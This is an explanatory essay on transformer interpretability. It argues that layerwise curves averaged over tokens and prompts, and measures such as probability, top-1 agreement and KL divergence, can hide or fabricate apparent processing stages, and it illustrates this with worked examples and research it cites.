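# How averaging over tokens and prompts can blur or create apparent processing stages in transformers

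## Reading processing stages from layer-by-layer curves

A transformer language model predicts the next piece of a text by passing the preceding text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Interpretability researchers, who study how such models work internally, want to know what different layers do. They commonly measure some quantity at every layer, average it over a large body of text, and plot the average against layer number to get a layerwise curve. Where the curve bends or drops, they often infer a boundary between stages. A stage is a run of adjacent layers that does one kind of work, distinct from the work of the layers before and after.

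The curve describes an average, but researchers usually use it to infer what happens inside the model on a given piece of text, which can differ from the average.

### Layers and the residual stream

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Much of this research began with OpenAI's GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The largest version of GPT-2 turns each token into a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers, and passes it through 48 layers.

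A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) part then transforms each token's vector on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. If h(ℓ) is the residual stream on entry to layer ℓ, and F(ℓ) is what the layer computes from it, then

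h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + F(ℓ).

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score (a logit) for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities, called the next-token distribution. The model produces one distribution at every position, so a text of a thousand tokens yields a thousand predictions, each with its own path through the layers.

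### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Because layers only add to the residual stream, the vector at a middle layer has the same number of dimensions as the final one and can often be read in the same coordinates. One can therefore apply the output step early to get a prediction from that layer. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed this method in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, and named it the logit lens. In effect, it sets the contributions of all the remaining layers to zero.

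In one of the post's examples, a sentence about GPT-3 had reached the fragment "aut". The lens gave "oreceptor" at intermediate layers and the correct "oregressive" only later. The outputs generally went from nonsense to shallow guesses to better ones, and nostalgebraist described the distributions as converging gradually on the final one. Individual tokens varied a lot, though. Uncertainty had usually fallen drastically by the middle layers, but in a passage that repeated the word "plasma", the right answer ranked first only in the very last layers.

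The logit lens is unreliable on some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token in more than half the layers was often the input token. They attribute part of the problem to drift, meaning that the same feature may take a different form at different depths, while the output step fits only the last one. Their remedy, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer, replacing h(ℓ) with A(ℓ)h(ℓ) + b(ℓ), where A(ℓ) is a matrix and b(ℓ) a constant vector, before applying the logit lens. They train each correction to match the model's own final distribution rather than the true next token, which gives the lens less reason to learn things that the model has not.

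The tuned lens produced plausible predictions from the same GPT-Neo model well before layer 21. A researcher using only the logit lens could easily have mistaken layer 21 for the start of a processing stage.

### From one token to a curve

A lens gives a probability distribution over the vocabulary for each token at each layer. Plotting these distributions as a curve requires reducing each one to a single number, and two common choices are entropy and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. It is zero if one vocabulary entry has all the probability, and about 15.6 bits if all 50,257 entries in GPT-2's vocabulary are equally likely. KL divergence measures how far a layer's distribution, q, is from the model's final distribution, p. It is the sum of p·log(p/q) over the vocabulary, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same.

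Write m(i, ℓ) for the chosen number at token i and layer ℓ. Fix the token and let the layer vary, and the result is that token's trajectory. Average over all N tokens at each layer, and the result is the layerwise curve:

M(ℓ) = (1/N) · Σ m(i, ℓ), summed over the tokens i.

The average M(ℓ) does not show how individual values are spread around it, but it is easily mistaken for a description of them. Belrose and colleagues write that a token's sequence of predictions tends to "converge smoothly" to the final output, with lower perplexity at each successive layer. They computed perplexity, a measure of average surprise at the actual next token, over a random sample of 16.4 million tokens. A smooth fall in perplexity is good evidence that predictions improve with depth across a corpus, but much weaker evidence that any one of them improves smoothly.

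### A four-stage hypothesis

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest attempt to read stages from such curves. It proposes that models work through four stages in order.

1. Detokenization: the early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering: the model builds up features of meaning, with little progress yet towards a prediction.
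3. Prediction ensembling: from about the midpoint, many components together turn those features into plausible next tokens.
4. Residual sharpening: the last layers suppress leftover features and narrow the distribution.

The evidence covers five families of models (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5) with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. By default, Lad and colleagues ran the models on one million tokens from random sequences of the Pile, a large public collection of varied text. They looked for several signatures of the hypothesized stages, rather than relying on a single curve, and checked whether these signatures changed at compatible depths.

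| Signature | Pattern over depth | What each point on the curve is |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of deleting the layer | Severe at the first layer, small in the middle, larger again at the end | Average over tokens |
| Attention to nearby tokens | Strong early, weaker with depth | Average over tokens and over the layer's attention heads |
| Entropy under the logit lens | High until about the midpoint, then a steady decline | Average over tokens |
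| KL divergence from the final output | Steady decline from about the midpoint | Average over tokens |
| Accuracy of a word-sense probe | Rises, peaks in the middle layers, falls | Share of test examples classified correctly |
| Number of prediction neurons | Rises from about the midpoint, peaks near 85% of depth | Count from the model's weights |
| Number of suppression neurons | Rises sharply near the end | Count from the model's weights |

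The deletion experiment skips one layer, passes the residual stream through unchanged and compares the output with that of the intact model. Lad and colleagues also swapped neighbouring layers. They report that models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy, which is based on the single most probable token. This range presumably excludes the first layer, since deleting it was catastrophic in every model. An intervention like this gives stronger evidence than observation, but the resulting curve is still an average. If deleting a layer leaves 90% of top predictions unchanged, the curve does not show whether the tokens affected are the same at each layer. A model can therefore be robust on average to the loss of a middle layer even if that layer is indispensable for a few tokens.

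For attention, they took the weight that each token gives to the tokens just before it, at distances from 1 to 16, and averaged over tokens and heads. The probe is a simple classifier, trained at each layer to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Its accuracy peaks where the lens still shows high entropy, and the case for a separate second stage rests largely on that mismatch: information about meaning is present, but the model has not yet turned it into a confident prediction. (One sentence of the paper has the KL divergence low in these early layers. That contradicts the decline from mid-depth described a page later, and is probably a slip.)

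### Counts that involve no tokens

The neuron counts are a different kind of evidence. A neuron is one unit of a layer's MLP, and when active it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix shows roughly how the neuron raises or lowers the score of each vocabulary entry. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) sorts neurons into types by the shape of these effects. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a small, coherent set of tokens and leaves the rest nearly unchanged, so its effects have high kurtosis (heavy tails) and positive skew. One in GPT-2 medium raises the scores of years from 1700 to 2050. A suppression neuron lowers the scores of its small set, so its effects also have high kurtosis but negative skew.

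Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starting points. Prediction neurons became more common after about the halfway point, until a sudden shift to suppression neurons at the end. Five Pythia models showed largely the same pattern. Lad and colleagues extended the count to 16 models.

This analysis runs no text through the model, so differences between tokens cannot blur the curve. Given the rule used to sort neurons into types, the sudden shift near the end is a real feature of the weights. But the number of neurons at each depth doesn't show how active they are on a particular token. Gurnee and colleagues observed that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress, so their activity depends heavily on context. Lad and colleagues also report that KL divergence falls most steeply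 where prediction neurons increase. Because the neuron counts involve no averaging over tokens, their agreement with the averaged KL curve makes it harder to dismiss the third stage as an accident of averaging. Even so, each token's own divergence may not fall steeply at that depth.

### How sharp are the boundaries?

Lad and colleagues write in their limitations that stage boundaries are approximate, that several stages may occur within a single layer, and that the framework "reflects aggregate trends, whereas individual tokens may follow distinct processing paths." The NeurIPS conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), is also cautiously worded, offering a "hypothesis" where the earlier abstract had a "framework". It also renames the last stage residual calibration.

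Later work has been less cautious than Lad and colleagues about the boundaries between stages. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models that run the same block of layers several times repeat the stages of an ordinary model on each pass. As background, it states that layers in ordinary transformers show distinct behaviours that "change sharply in depth", and cites Lad and colleagues as the origin of the idea. "Sharply" is defensible for some signatures, such as the damage from deleting the first layer or the late surge of suppression neurons. But it fits the lens curves badly, since Lad and colleagues describe a steady decline there and a model "gradually committing" to an output. Blayney and colleagues also draw on a 2026 paper by Queipo-de-Llano and others, which ties one stage to a sharp drop in the entropy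 of the residual stream, so their claim need not rest on the four-stage work alone.

We cannot tell from these averages whether a single token's change across layers is sharp or gradual, and there are two ways to get it wrong.

One mistake is to read a slope in the averaged curve as gradual change in individual tokens. Suppose each token's prediction settles abruptly, within a single layer, but the layer differs from token to token. The average will then decline gradually across the layers where tokens settle. This could wholly or partly explain the steady fall in KL divergence from the midpoint onwards. It is plausible because *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that models predict function words such as "the" in earlier layers than content words.

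A curve can also jump when the model changes gradually. Suppose the score of the token the model finally predicts rises a little at each of ten layers and overtakes its nearest rival at the seventh. If we record only whether the top token matches the final one, the result is "no" for six layers and "yes" from the seventh on. If most predictions cross over at about the same depth, the averaged curve jumps there too. This jump comes from the cut-off in the measurement but can be mistaken for a boundary between stages in the model.

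A cut-off can turn each token's gradual climb into a step, and averaging over tokens that step at different layers can then turn the steps back into a slope. This slope would look gradual, as the underlying change is, but its width would reflect the spread of layers at which tokens crossed the cut-off, not how many layers each token took to climb.

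## Why an average cannot show how abruptly single tokens change

Suppose every token changes abruptly. Token i has a score m(i, ℓ) at layer ℓ, such as the probability that a lens gives to the model's eventual prediction. The score is 0 at every layer before the token's transition layer, c(i), and 1 from c(i) onwards. Real scores are messier, but one can rescale them to run from 0 to 1, and flip a quantity that falls, such as KL divergence.

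The average of a list of zeros and ones is the share of ones, so

M(ℓ) = the share of tokens with c(i) ≤ ℓ.

The rise from one layer to the next is

M(ℓ) − M(ℓ−1) = r(ℓ), where r(ℓ) is the share of tokens with c(i) = ℓ.

At each layer, the height of the curve is therefore the share of tokens that have already jumped, and its slope is the share that jump at that layer. The curve is the cumulative distribution of the tokens' transition layers.

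Any averaged curve that starts at 0, never falls and ends at 1 could come from tokens that each jump from 0 to 1 in a single layer, with the share that jumps at each layer equal to the curve's rise there. It could also come from tokens that all follow the curve itself. A larger sample doesn't help distinguish the two populations, because it only makes the average more precise, and both have the same average.

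A steep average curve reveals more about single tokens than a shallow one. If scores must lie between 0 and 1 and the average rises by 0.9 between two adjacent layers, then at least 80% of tokens must rise by 0.5 or more there. With fewer, the average rise would fall short of 0.9 even if those tokens rose by the full 1 and the rest by almost 0.5. This argument requires a limit on each token's contribution. KL divergence has no upper limit, so a few tokens with very large values could make the average fall steeply by themselves. In any case, the decline that Lad and colleagues found was too shallow to rule out either population.

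### The same problem in learning curves

Psychologists faced this problem with learning curves long before anyone plotted curves over layers. They trained a group of animals or people on a task, averaged the group's performance at each stage of practice, and took a gradual curve as evidence of gradual learning. A 2022 review, *Slow or sudden*, traces objections to this practice back to Krechevsky in the 1930s. The best-known statement of the problem is a 1956 paper by W. K. Estes, *The Problem of Inference from Curves Based on Group Data*. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* (Smith and Ell, 2015) recounts his warning that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same mean curve. Estes concluded that averaged data generally cannot determine the form of the individual curves. He also worked out when averaging preserves that form. If everyone's curve follows the same formula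 with different parameter values, the average follows it too, with the average parameter values, provided that the formula's second and higher derivatives with respect to its parameters are all zero. A + B·t² meets this condition, but A·e^(−B·t) does not, because B is in the exponent. A step also fails, because its parameter is the place where it jumps. The average of a step at layer 10 and a step at layer 20 has a half-sized step at each of those layers, rather than one full step at layer 15.

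Smith and Ell simulated this problem for people learning to sort objects into two categories. Their 50 simulated learners each completed 100 blocks of six trials. Each began near chance (50% correct) and jumped to almost perfect accuracy from one block to the next. The block at which this happened varied, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 32. The averaged curve looked like continuous learning, and Smith and Ell say it shows "what *no participant was doing*". With that much variation, the average should rise by only about 0.6 percentage points per block at its steepest, whereas each learner gained nearly 50 points in a single block.

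They also point out that a smooth group curve is consistent with a theory of gradual learning. A researcher can fit a gradual model to the curve and treat the good fit as support for the model, although averaging would have made the curve smooth even if each individual had learned abruptly. Such inferences remain common. *Revisiting Hebb*, a 2026 review of how memory for a set of items improves when the set recurs, notes that nearly every experiment shows gradual improvement in the pooled data, but that this does not guarantee that any individual learns gradually.

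### Changes that take several layers

Real tokens need not jump within one layer. Suppose instead that all tokens go through the same rise, each at its own depth. Let S(d) be the fraction of the change that a token has completed d layers after its transition layer, which now marks the middle of the rise. Negative values of d refer to earlier layers. Then m(i, ℓ) = S(ℓ − c(i)), and grouping the tokens by transition layer gives

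M(ℓ) = Σ r(k) · S(ℓ − k), summed over the layers k.

To get the slope, let g(d) = S(d) − S(d−1), the part of a token's change that takes place at distance d from its transition layer. Then

M(ℓ) − M(ℓ−1) = Σ r(k) · g(ℓ − k).

The right-hand side is the convolution of r and g. It is the sum of copies of g, one placed at each layer k and scaled by the share of tokens whose transition layer is k. If each change takes one layer, the result is r, as before. If every token has the same transition layer, the result is g, and the averaged curve shows the trajectory of a single token. In all other cases, the result blurs the two together.

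The averaged curve is a convolution of two distributions. One corresponds to between-token spread, which is how far apart the transition layers of different tokens lie, and the other to within-token width, which is the number of layers over which one token's change takes place. A researcher cannot separate the two from the averaged curve alone, because convolution gives the same result in either order. Swapping the distributions can turn narrow changes at widely scattered layers into wide changes at closely grouped layers while leaving the curve exactly the same. To recover one distribution, a researcher needs to know the other, and that requires data on individual tokens.

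The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* plots the error rates of five people of different ability on problems of increasing difficulty. All five curves rise equally steeply. When such curves lie at different points along the difficulty scale, their plain average rises more slowly than any of them.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, derive the same convolution for language models, but over training rather than over layers. A model's average loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls along a smooth power law during training. This could happen because the loss on every individual token follows a power law, or because the model learns each token fairly suddenly, at times spread out so that the average follows one.

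To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues describe each token's loss by a logistic (S-shaped) curve with three main parameters:

- τ, the point in training at the centre of the drop;
- λ, the sharpness of the drop;
- Δ, the size of the drop.

The slope of a single token's curve is then a pulse centred on τ, with a width of roughly 1/λ and an area of Δ. They chose the logistic as a simple way to locate the main drop in noisy data, and do not claim that learning follows it exactly. They shift all the pulses to a common centre and average them into a template. If most tokens resemble the template, the slope of the overall loss curve is approximately the template convolved with the distribution of τ. To test whether real tokens resemble the template, they aligned the trajectories of single tokens.

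The same condition applies to layers. If tokens that change late also change more slowly, no single g describes them all, and the average can't be separated into a distribution of layers and a shared shape.

### How much of the curve's width comes from spread

For logistic changes, there is a simple formula for how much the averaging widens the curve. Treat depth as continuous and let every token rise as

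S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/s)),

where x is the distance from the token's own centre and s is a scale measured in layers. A token takes about 4.4·s layers to go from 10% to 90% of its change.

An averaged curve that rises from 0 to 1 has the form of a cumulative probability distribution, so it has a variance, which measures how wide the rise is. One can think of each point in that distribution as the sum of two independent random quantities: a token's centre, and a distance from that centre drawn from the logistic distribution. The variances of independent quantities add. The logistic distribution has variance π²s²/3, so if the centres have variance v,

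total variance = π²s²/3 + v.

With s = 0.5, a single token's change has a standard deviation of about 0.9 layers (variance 0.82) and goes from 10% to 90% complete in just over two layers. If the centres have a standard deviation of 5 layers (variance 25), the total variance is 25.8 and the averaged curve has a standard deviation of 5.1 layers. About 97% of the total variance comes from differences between the tokens' centres.

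Because the variances add, the larger source of width hides the smaller one. Doubling s to 1, so that every token takes twice as many layers to change, increases the standard deviation of the averaged curve only from 5.1 to 5.3 layers. That difference would be hard to notice on a plot.

A very different population of tokens can have the same total variance. If every token's centre is at the same layer and s is about 2.8, each token takes about 12 layers to go from 10% to 90%, and the averaged curve again has a standard deviation of 5.1 layers. The two averages may differ slightly in shape, since the logistic distribution has heavier tails than, for example, a normal distribution. But a researcher could use that difference only if they already knew how the centres were distributed, which is part of what they were trying to learn from the curve.

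Since v cannot be negative, the formula does show that s can be at most √(3V)/π, where V is the total variance. Single tokens may change much faster than the average, but they cannot change more slowly if they all share one scale.

The formula also works when s differs between tokens, if the first term is replaced with its average over tokens. This holds even if tokens that change at later layers also change more gradually. If some tokens change by more than others, each counts in proportion to the size of its change. The formula fails when some scores rise while others fall, because opposite changes cancel. If half the tokens jump from 0 to 1 at layer 12 and the other half drop from 1 to 0 there, the average stays at 0.5 throughout, even though every token changes.

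### Three sets of tokens in a 32-layer model

The following sets of tokens are invented, and each belongs to a 32-layer model. All scores start at 0 and end at 1.

- **Set A:** each token jumps from 0 to 1 at a single layer. The jumps fall on layers 9 to 24, with the same number of tokens at each.
- **Set B:** every token rises by 1/16 at each layer from 9 to 24, so all the trajectories are identical.
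- **Set C:** each token rises by 1/8 per layer over eight layers and reaches one half at layer c. The values of c run from 9 to 24 and are equally common. A token with c = 16, for example, begins to rise at layer 13 and reaches 1 at layer 20.

We can measure each set by its average score or by a thresholded metric, which records only whether a quantity has passed a cut-off. For the thresholded metric, we count a token as a success if its score is at least 0.5 and plot the share of successes.

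| Layer | Average score: A | Average score: B | Average score: C | Share at 0.5 or more: A | Share at 0.5 or more: B | Share at 0.5 or more: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 15 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
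| 28 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average score cannot identify how individual tokens change. Sets A and B have the same average at every layer, (ℓ − 8)/16 between layers 8 and 24, although a token in A changes sixteen times as fast as a token in B. They are the extreme case of swapping two distributions, one for where different tokens change and one for how each token's change is spread over layers. In A, all of the average curve's width comes from tokens changing at different layers, and in B all of it comes from the width of each token's change.

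Set C lies between them, and its average is nearly the same too. From layer 12 to layer 21 it rises at the same rate as the other two but is 0.03 lower. The main difference is at the ends, where the curve for C bends gradually instead of turning sharply. These bends don't show that single tokens change gradually, because one-layer jumps can produce them too. For example, 1 token in 128 could jump at layer 6, 2 in 128 at layer 7, and so on up to 8 in 128 at layer 13. The share would stay at 8 in 128 through layer 21, then fall by 1 in 128 per layer until it was back to 1 in 128 at layer 28. The average of these jumps is exactly that of Set C.

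The 0.5 cut-off leaves Set A unchanged because its scores were already 0 or 1. In Set B, every token reaches 0.5 at layer 16, so the share of successes jumps from 0% to 100% in that layer, even though each token's score rises by 1/16, the same as in the adjacent layers.

Thresholding makes Set C identical to Set A. Each token in C passes the cut-off at its own layer c, so its record is a run of failures followed by a run of successes, like that of a token in A. The averages match because the individual records match. Following tokens one by one, the obvious remedy for averaging, therefore doesn't help here, because a single token's thresholded trajectory cannot show whether the change took one layer or eight.

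With the original scores, a researcher could tell all three sets apart by raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.75. Tokens in A would pass it at the same layers as before, the jump in B would move from layer 16 to layer 20, and every token in C would pass two layers later. This isn't possible with top-1 agreement, which records whether the top-ranked token at a layer matches the model's final choice. Its cut-off is fixed at the point where one token overtakes another, and it discards the scores that would show how quickly that happened.

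## Choosing a measure that does not create the jump

Cut-offs are not the only source of artificial jumps. Other common measures bend a token's scores, which can make a steady change look sudden. The simplest case has two candidate tokens and a logit margin, which is the score of one candidate minus that of its strongest rival. Suppose that in a 30-layer model the margin of the eventual winner is −10 at layer 10 and rises by exactly 1 per layer, reaching +10 at layer 30. With only two candidates, softmax turns a margin m into the probability

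p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The table shows five measures of this invented climb. Entropy and KL divergence use natural logarithms, so they are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Layer | Logit margin | Top-1 agreement | Probability | Entropy | KL from final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | no | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| 14 | −6 | no | 0.00 | 0.02 | 6.00 |
| 16 | −4 | no | 0.02 | 0.09 | 4.02 |
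| 18 | −2 | no | 0.12 | 0.37 | 2.13 |
| 20 | 0 | tie | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 22 | 2 | yes | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 24 | 4 | yes | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 26 | 6 | yes | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 10 | yes | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Top-1 agreement is a step by construction, and so is any rank cut-off, such as whether the token is in the top ten. Raw rank isn't much better, because it changes only when one token's score passes another's. If a token's score rises steadily, its rank changes quickly where other tokens' scores are close together and slowly where they are far apart.

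The probability goes from 0.12 to 0.88 in four layers, although the margin climbs for twenty. The probability follows the logistic curve used earlier to calculate how much averaging widens a change. If the margin rises by k logits per layer, the curve's scale s is 1/k layers, and the probability takes about 4.4/k layers to go from 10% to 90%. At 4 logits per layer, that is about one layer, so the change looks like a switch even if the margin rises just as fast for ten layers before and after it.

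A full vocabulary moves this jump to a later layer without changing its width. If the other 50,256 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary all have a score of 0, the winning token needs a score of about 10.8 to reach a probability of one half. If its score rises by 1 logit per layer, it reaches that point almost eleven layers after its score equaled the others.

Entropy rises and then falls, and it has the same value at layers 18 and 22 even though the model favours different tokens at those layers. KL divergence from the final output falls by about 1 nat per layer until the token that ends up on top has nearly caught up with its rival, then flattens out, so its curve bends where top-1 agreement jumps. KL divergence must reach zero at the last layer whatever the model does, so only the shape of its decline is informative.

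These distortions also appear in real models. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) plot several measures for the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" in GPT-2 medium. Activation patching copies internal values from a run on one prompt into a run on another, here layer by layer, to see which values change the output. The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15, as the answer moves into second and then first place. Its probability jumps around layer 17, although the margin rises only modestly there. The logarithm of the probability stops rising noticeably after layer 17, though the model's confidence can still grow a lot. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

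The choice of measure can also change which part of a model looks important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on a factual recall task. Their ratio for the relative effect at the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 using probability and 1.22 using the logit difference. When they corrupted the prompt in a different way, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, respectively.

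### The final normalisation rescales the margin

The logit margin is the only column in the table that shows the climb as steady, but only because the example was set up in logits. In a real model the margin depends on the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its own size before the unembedding. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) writes the difference between two tokens' scores, apart from a constant, as

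margin = N(h) / σ(h).

Here N(h) is the evidence for one token over the other in the residual stream h, and σ(h) is the standard deviation of h across its coordinates. The usual logit lens applies the final normalisation at every layer, so σ differs at each point on the curve.

The residual stream tends to grow with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple reason: if each layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the total after L layers has a length of about √L. Suppose each layer also adds one unit of evidence, which is a small part of what it writes. Then N grows like L and σ like √L, so the margin also grows like √L. In suitable units, the margin is 2 after 4 layers, 4 after 16 and 6 after 36. Later layers look less important on this curve because they raise the margin by less, even though every layer contributes the same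 amount of evidence.

Growth in real models is less regular than that. *Representation of syntax in LLMs* (2026) reports that the residual stream's norm rises sharply at the deepest layers of models that normalise the input to each layer, as most current ones do. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, the size of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream drops sharply near the middle and recovers only in the last few layers.

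The margin can also jump without any new evidence. If a late layer cancels part of the residual stream that has no bearing on either token, and this halves σ, a margin of 3 becomes 6. The last of Lad and colleagues' four stages, in which the final layers suppress leftover features, could raise margins this way. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracks the margin between the top two tokens in Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. It reports a steep surge over the final two to four layers of the instruction-tuned versions, and describes these layers as margin amplifiers. This surge could come from a rise in N, a fall in σ, or both, and plotting them separately would show which. The margin between the top two tokens at each layer also can't be negative, so in the invented climb it would fall from 10 to 0 and rise again, with a sharp corner at layer 20, where the tokens swap places.

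However, models appear to use σ to regulate their confidence, so a change in it isn't necessarily an artefact. Gurnee and colleagues studied "entropy neurons", which raise the norm of the residual stream and so squeeze all the logits together, while leaving their order largely unchanged. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) compared six such neurons with 100 random ones. For some of the six, only a small fraction of the total effect bypassed the normalisation. A jump in the margin caused by a change in σ is therefore a real change in what the model would output at that layer, but it doesn't show that the layer added new evidence for the answer.

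*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains that a common remedy is to hold σ constant so that the contributions of different components to a logit add up. For a layerwise curve, one can use the last layer's σ at every layer. The curve then shows how much of the final margin the model has written by each layer, rather than what the model would predict if it stopped there.

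Holding σ constant also introduces an error. If a layer doubles the whole residual stream, N and the frozen margin both double, but the model's actual margin does not change. *READ* (2026), a study of a video model, finds that 32–44% of the direction used to read out a logit lies along the residual stream itself, where additions change only the stream's length and do not affect the logit. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) gives an idea of the error's size in GPT-2, where treating the normalisation as linear made estimates of each attention head's effect on the logits wrong by about 49% of the true effect on average. In a version of the model without the normalisation, the estimates were exact.

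### Sharpness depends on the scale

In the two-candidate example, probability and margin contain the same information, since each can be calculated from the other, but probability traces an S across the layers and margin traces a straight line. More generally, any trajectory that rises at every layer can be turned into any other rising shape by an increasing function that maps each of its values to the other shape's value at the same layer. A ramp can therefore become a near-step without changing which of any two layers has the higher value. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses the extreme case, a cut-off, to show how steady progress with model scale can look like a sudden ability.

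A claim that a change is sharp therefore needs a scale whose units have a meaning independent of the plot. Logits are a reasonable choice because adding 1 to the margin multiplies the odds between two tokens by about 2.7, whatever the odds were before. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logit differences are also closer to how the model works. A component adds a vector to the residual stream, so it can easily add 1 to a margin, but it can't easily multiply the margin by 1.5 or add 0.20 to a probability. They acknowledge that this holds only "up to layer norm" and fails where a component's output depends on the existing margin.

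Nats also have a consistent meaning. KL divergence from the final output is the average extra surprise from using a layer's distribution to predict tokens drawn from the final one, and a fall of 1 nat means the same at any height on the curve. But a meaningful unit does not make a measure neutral. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) measures how quickly predictions change by taking the KL divergence between adjacent layers, averaged over its two directions. With two candidates, this equals half the change in probability times the change in margin. In the invented climb, it is about 0.12 nats between layers 20 and 21, but only 0.00004 between layers 10 and 11. That looks like a burst of activity at the crossover, even though the divergence from the final output falls steadily up to it. Both measures are correct, but the first measures how much the prediction changes between adjacent layers,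 while the second measures how much it still differs from the final output.

If a quantity is exactly the same at two layers, any function of it is too, so that finding does not depend on the scale. But a curve that only looks flat on one scale can rise on another. The probability in the table rounds to 0.00 at both layer 10 and layer 14, while the margin rises by 4.

### How a few prompts can move the mean

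Even with a suitable measure, a few prompts can make a curve jump. Suppose that at some layer the right answer is at rank 1 for 99 prompts and at rank 5,001 for one. If the answer for that one prompt moves to rank 1 at the next layer, the mean rank drops from 51 to 1 while the median stays at 1. The plot of the mean then shows a large transition, although the rank changed for only one prompt in 100.

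The median avoids this problem but can hide a large minority of prompts. It would stay at 1 even if the answer still ranked far from the top on 49 of the 100 prompts. Averaging the logarithms of the ranks is a compromise. It gives a typical rank of about 1.09 in this example, but it makes a move from 5,001 to 501 count about as much as one from 10 to 1. A single prompt can also dominate average KL divergence. If 99 prompts have a divergence of 0.1 nats and one has 20, that one prompt accounts for two-thirds of the mean.

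### Recent practice

In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) apply these measures to 26 protein language models from seven families. These models predict the amino acids in a protein much as a text model predicts words. For each layer, they plot both top-1 overlap, their term for top-1 agreement, and the KL divergence from the final output. They report both because top-1 overlap is easier to interpret but can hide shifts in probability that leave the top choice unchanged.

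Across families, they report that the overlap is often already fairly high in early layers and stays stable, while the KL divergence starts to fall clearly only later. They infer that the top prediction is often fixed well before the last layer, and that later layers mainly refine the model's confidence. This pattern supports the idea of refinement, because if KL falls while overlap does not rise, probabilities are moving but few top choices are changing. It is weaker evidence that top choices are fixed early, because a stable overlap could include different positions at different layers, and in the larger ESM2 models the biggest gains in overlap came in the final layers.

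In their layer-skipping heatmaps, Siji and colleagues record the maximum effect over positions and prompts, so a single position in one of 40 proteins can determine the value of a cell. The maximum can show whether a layer ever matters, but not how often.

*Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2025) uses entropy alone, recording the entropy of the logit lens's prediction at every layer to give each token an "entropy profile". The case for entropy is that vocabulary entries have no natural order, so a mean or variance over them is meaningless, whereas entropy is a single number that does not depend on their order.

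They interpret a rise in entropy from one layer to the next as the model considering more candidates, and a fall as pruning them. To check this, they counted the tokens in the smallest set holding 60% of the probability. Changes in entropy and changes in this count had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.88 in four models. These correlations are good evidence for the direction of change but provide little evidence about its sharpness, because a rank correlation stays the same under any increasing rescaling.

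Averaged over 32 generated tokens, entropy started high and gradually fell in GPT models, while in Llama models it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell at the end. The low start could come from the logit lens returning the input token, as Belrose and colleagues found it often did on some other models. Entropy can't distinguish that from a confident prediction, so a low start doesn't necessarily mean that Llama models form a prediction early and then revise it. Ali and colleagues recognise that individual tokens vary a lot, and in most of their experiments they keep the profiles of successive tokens side by side instead of averaging them.

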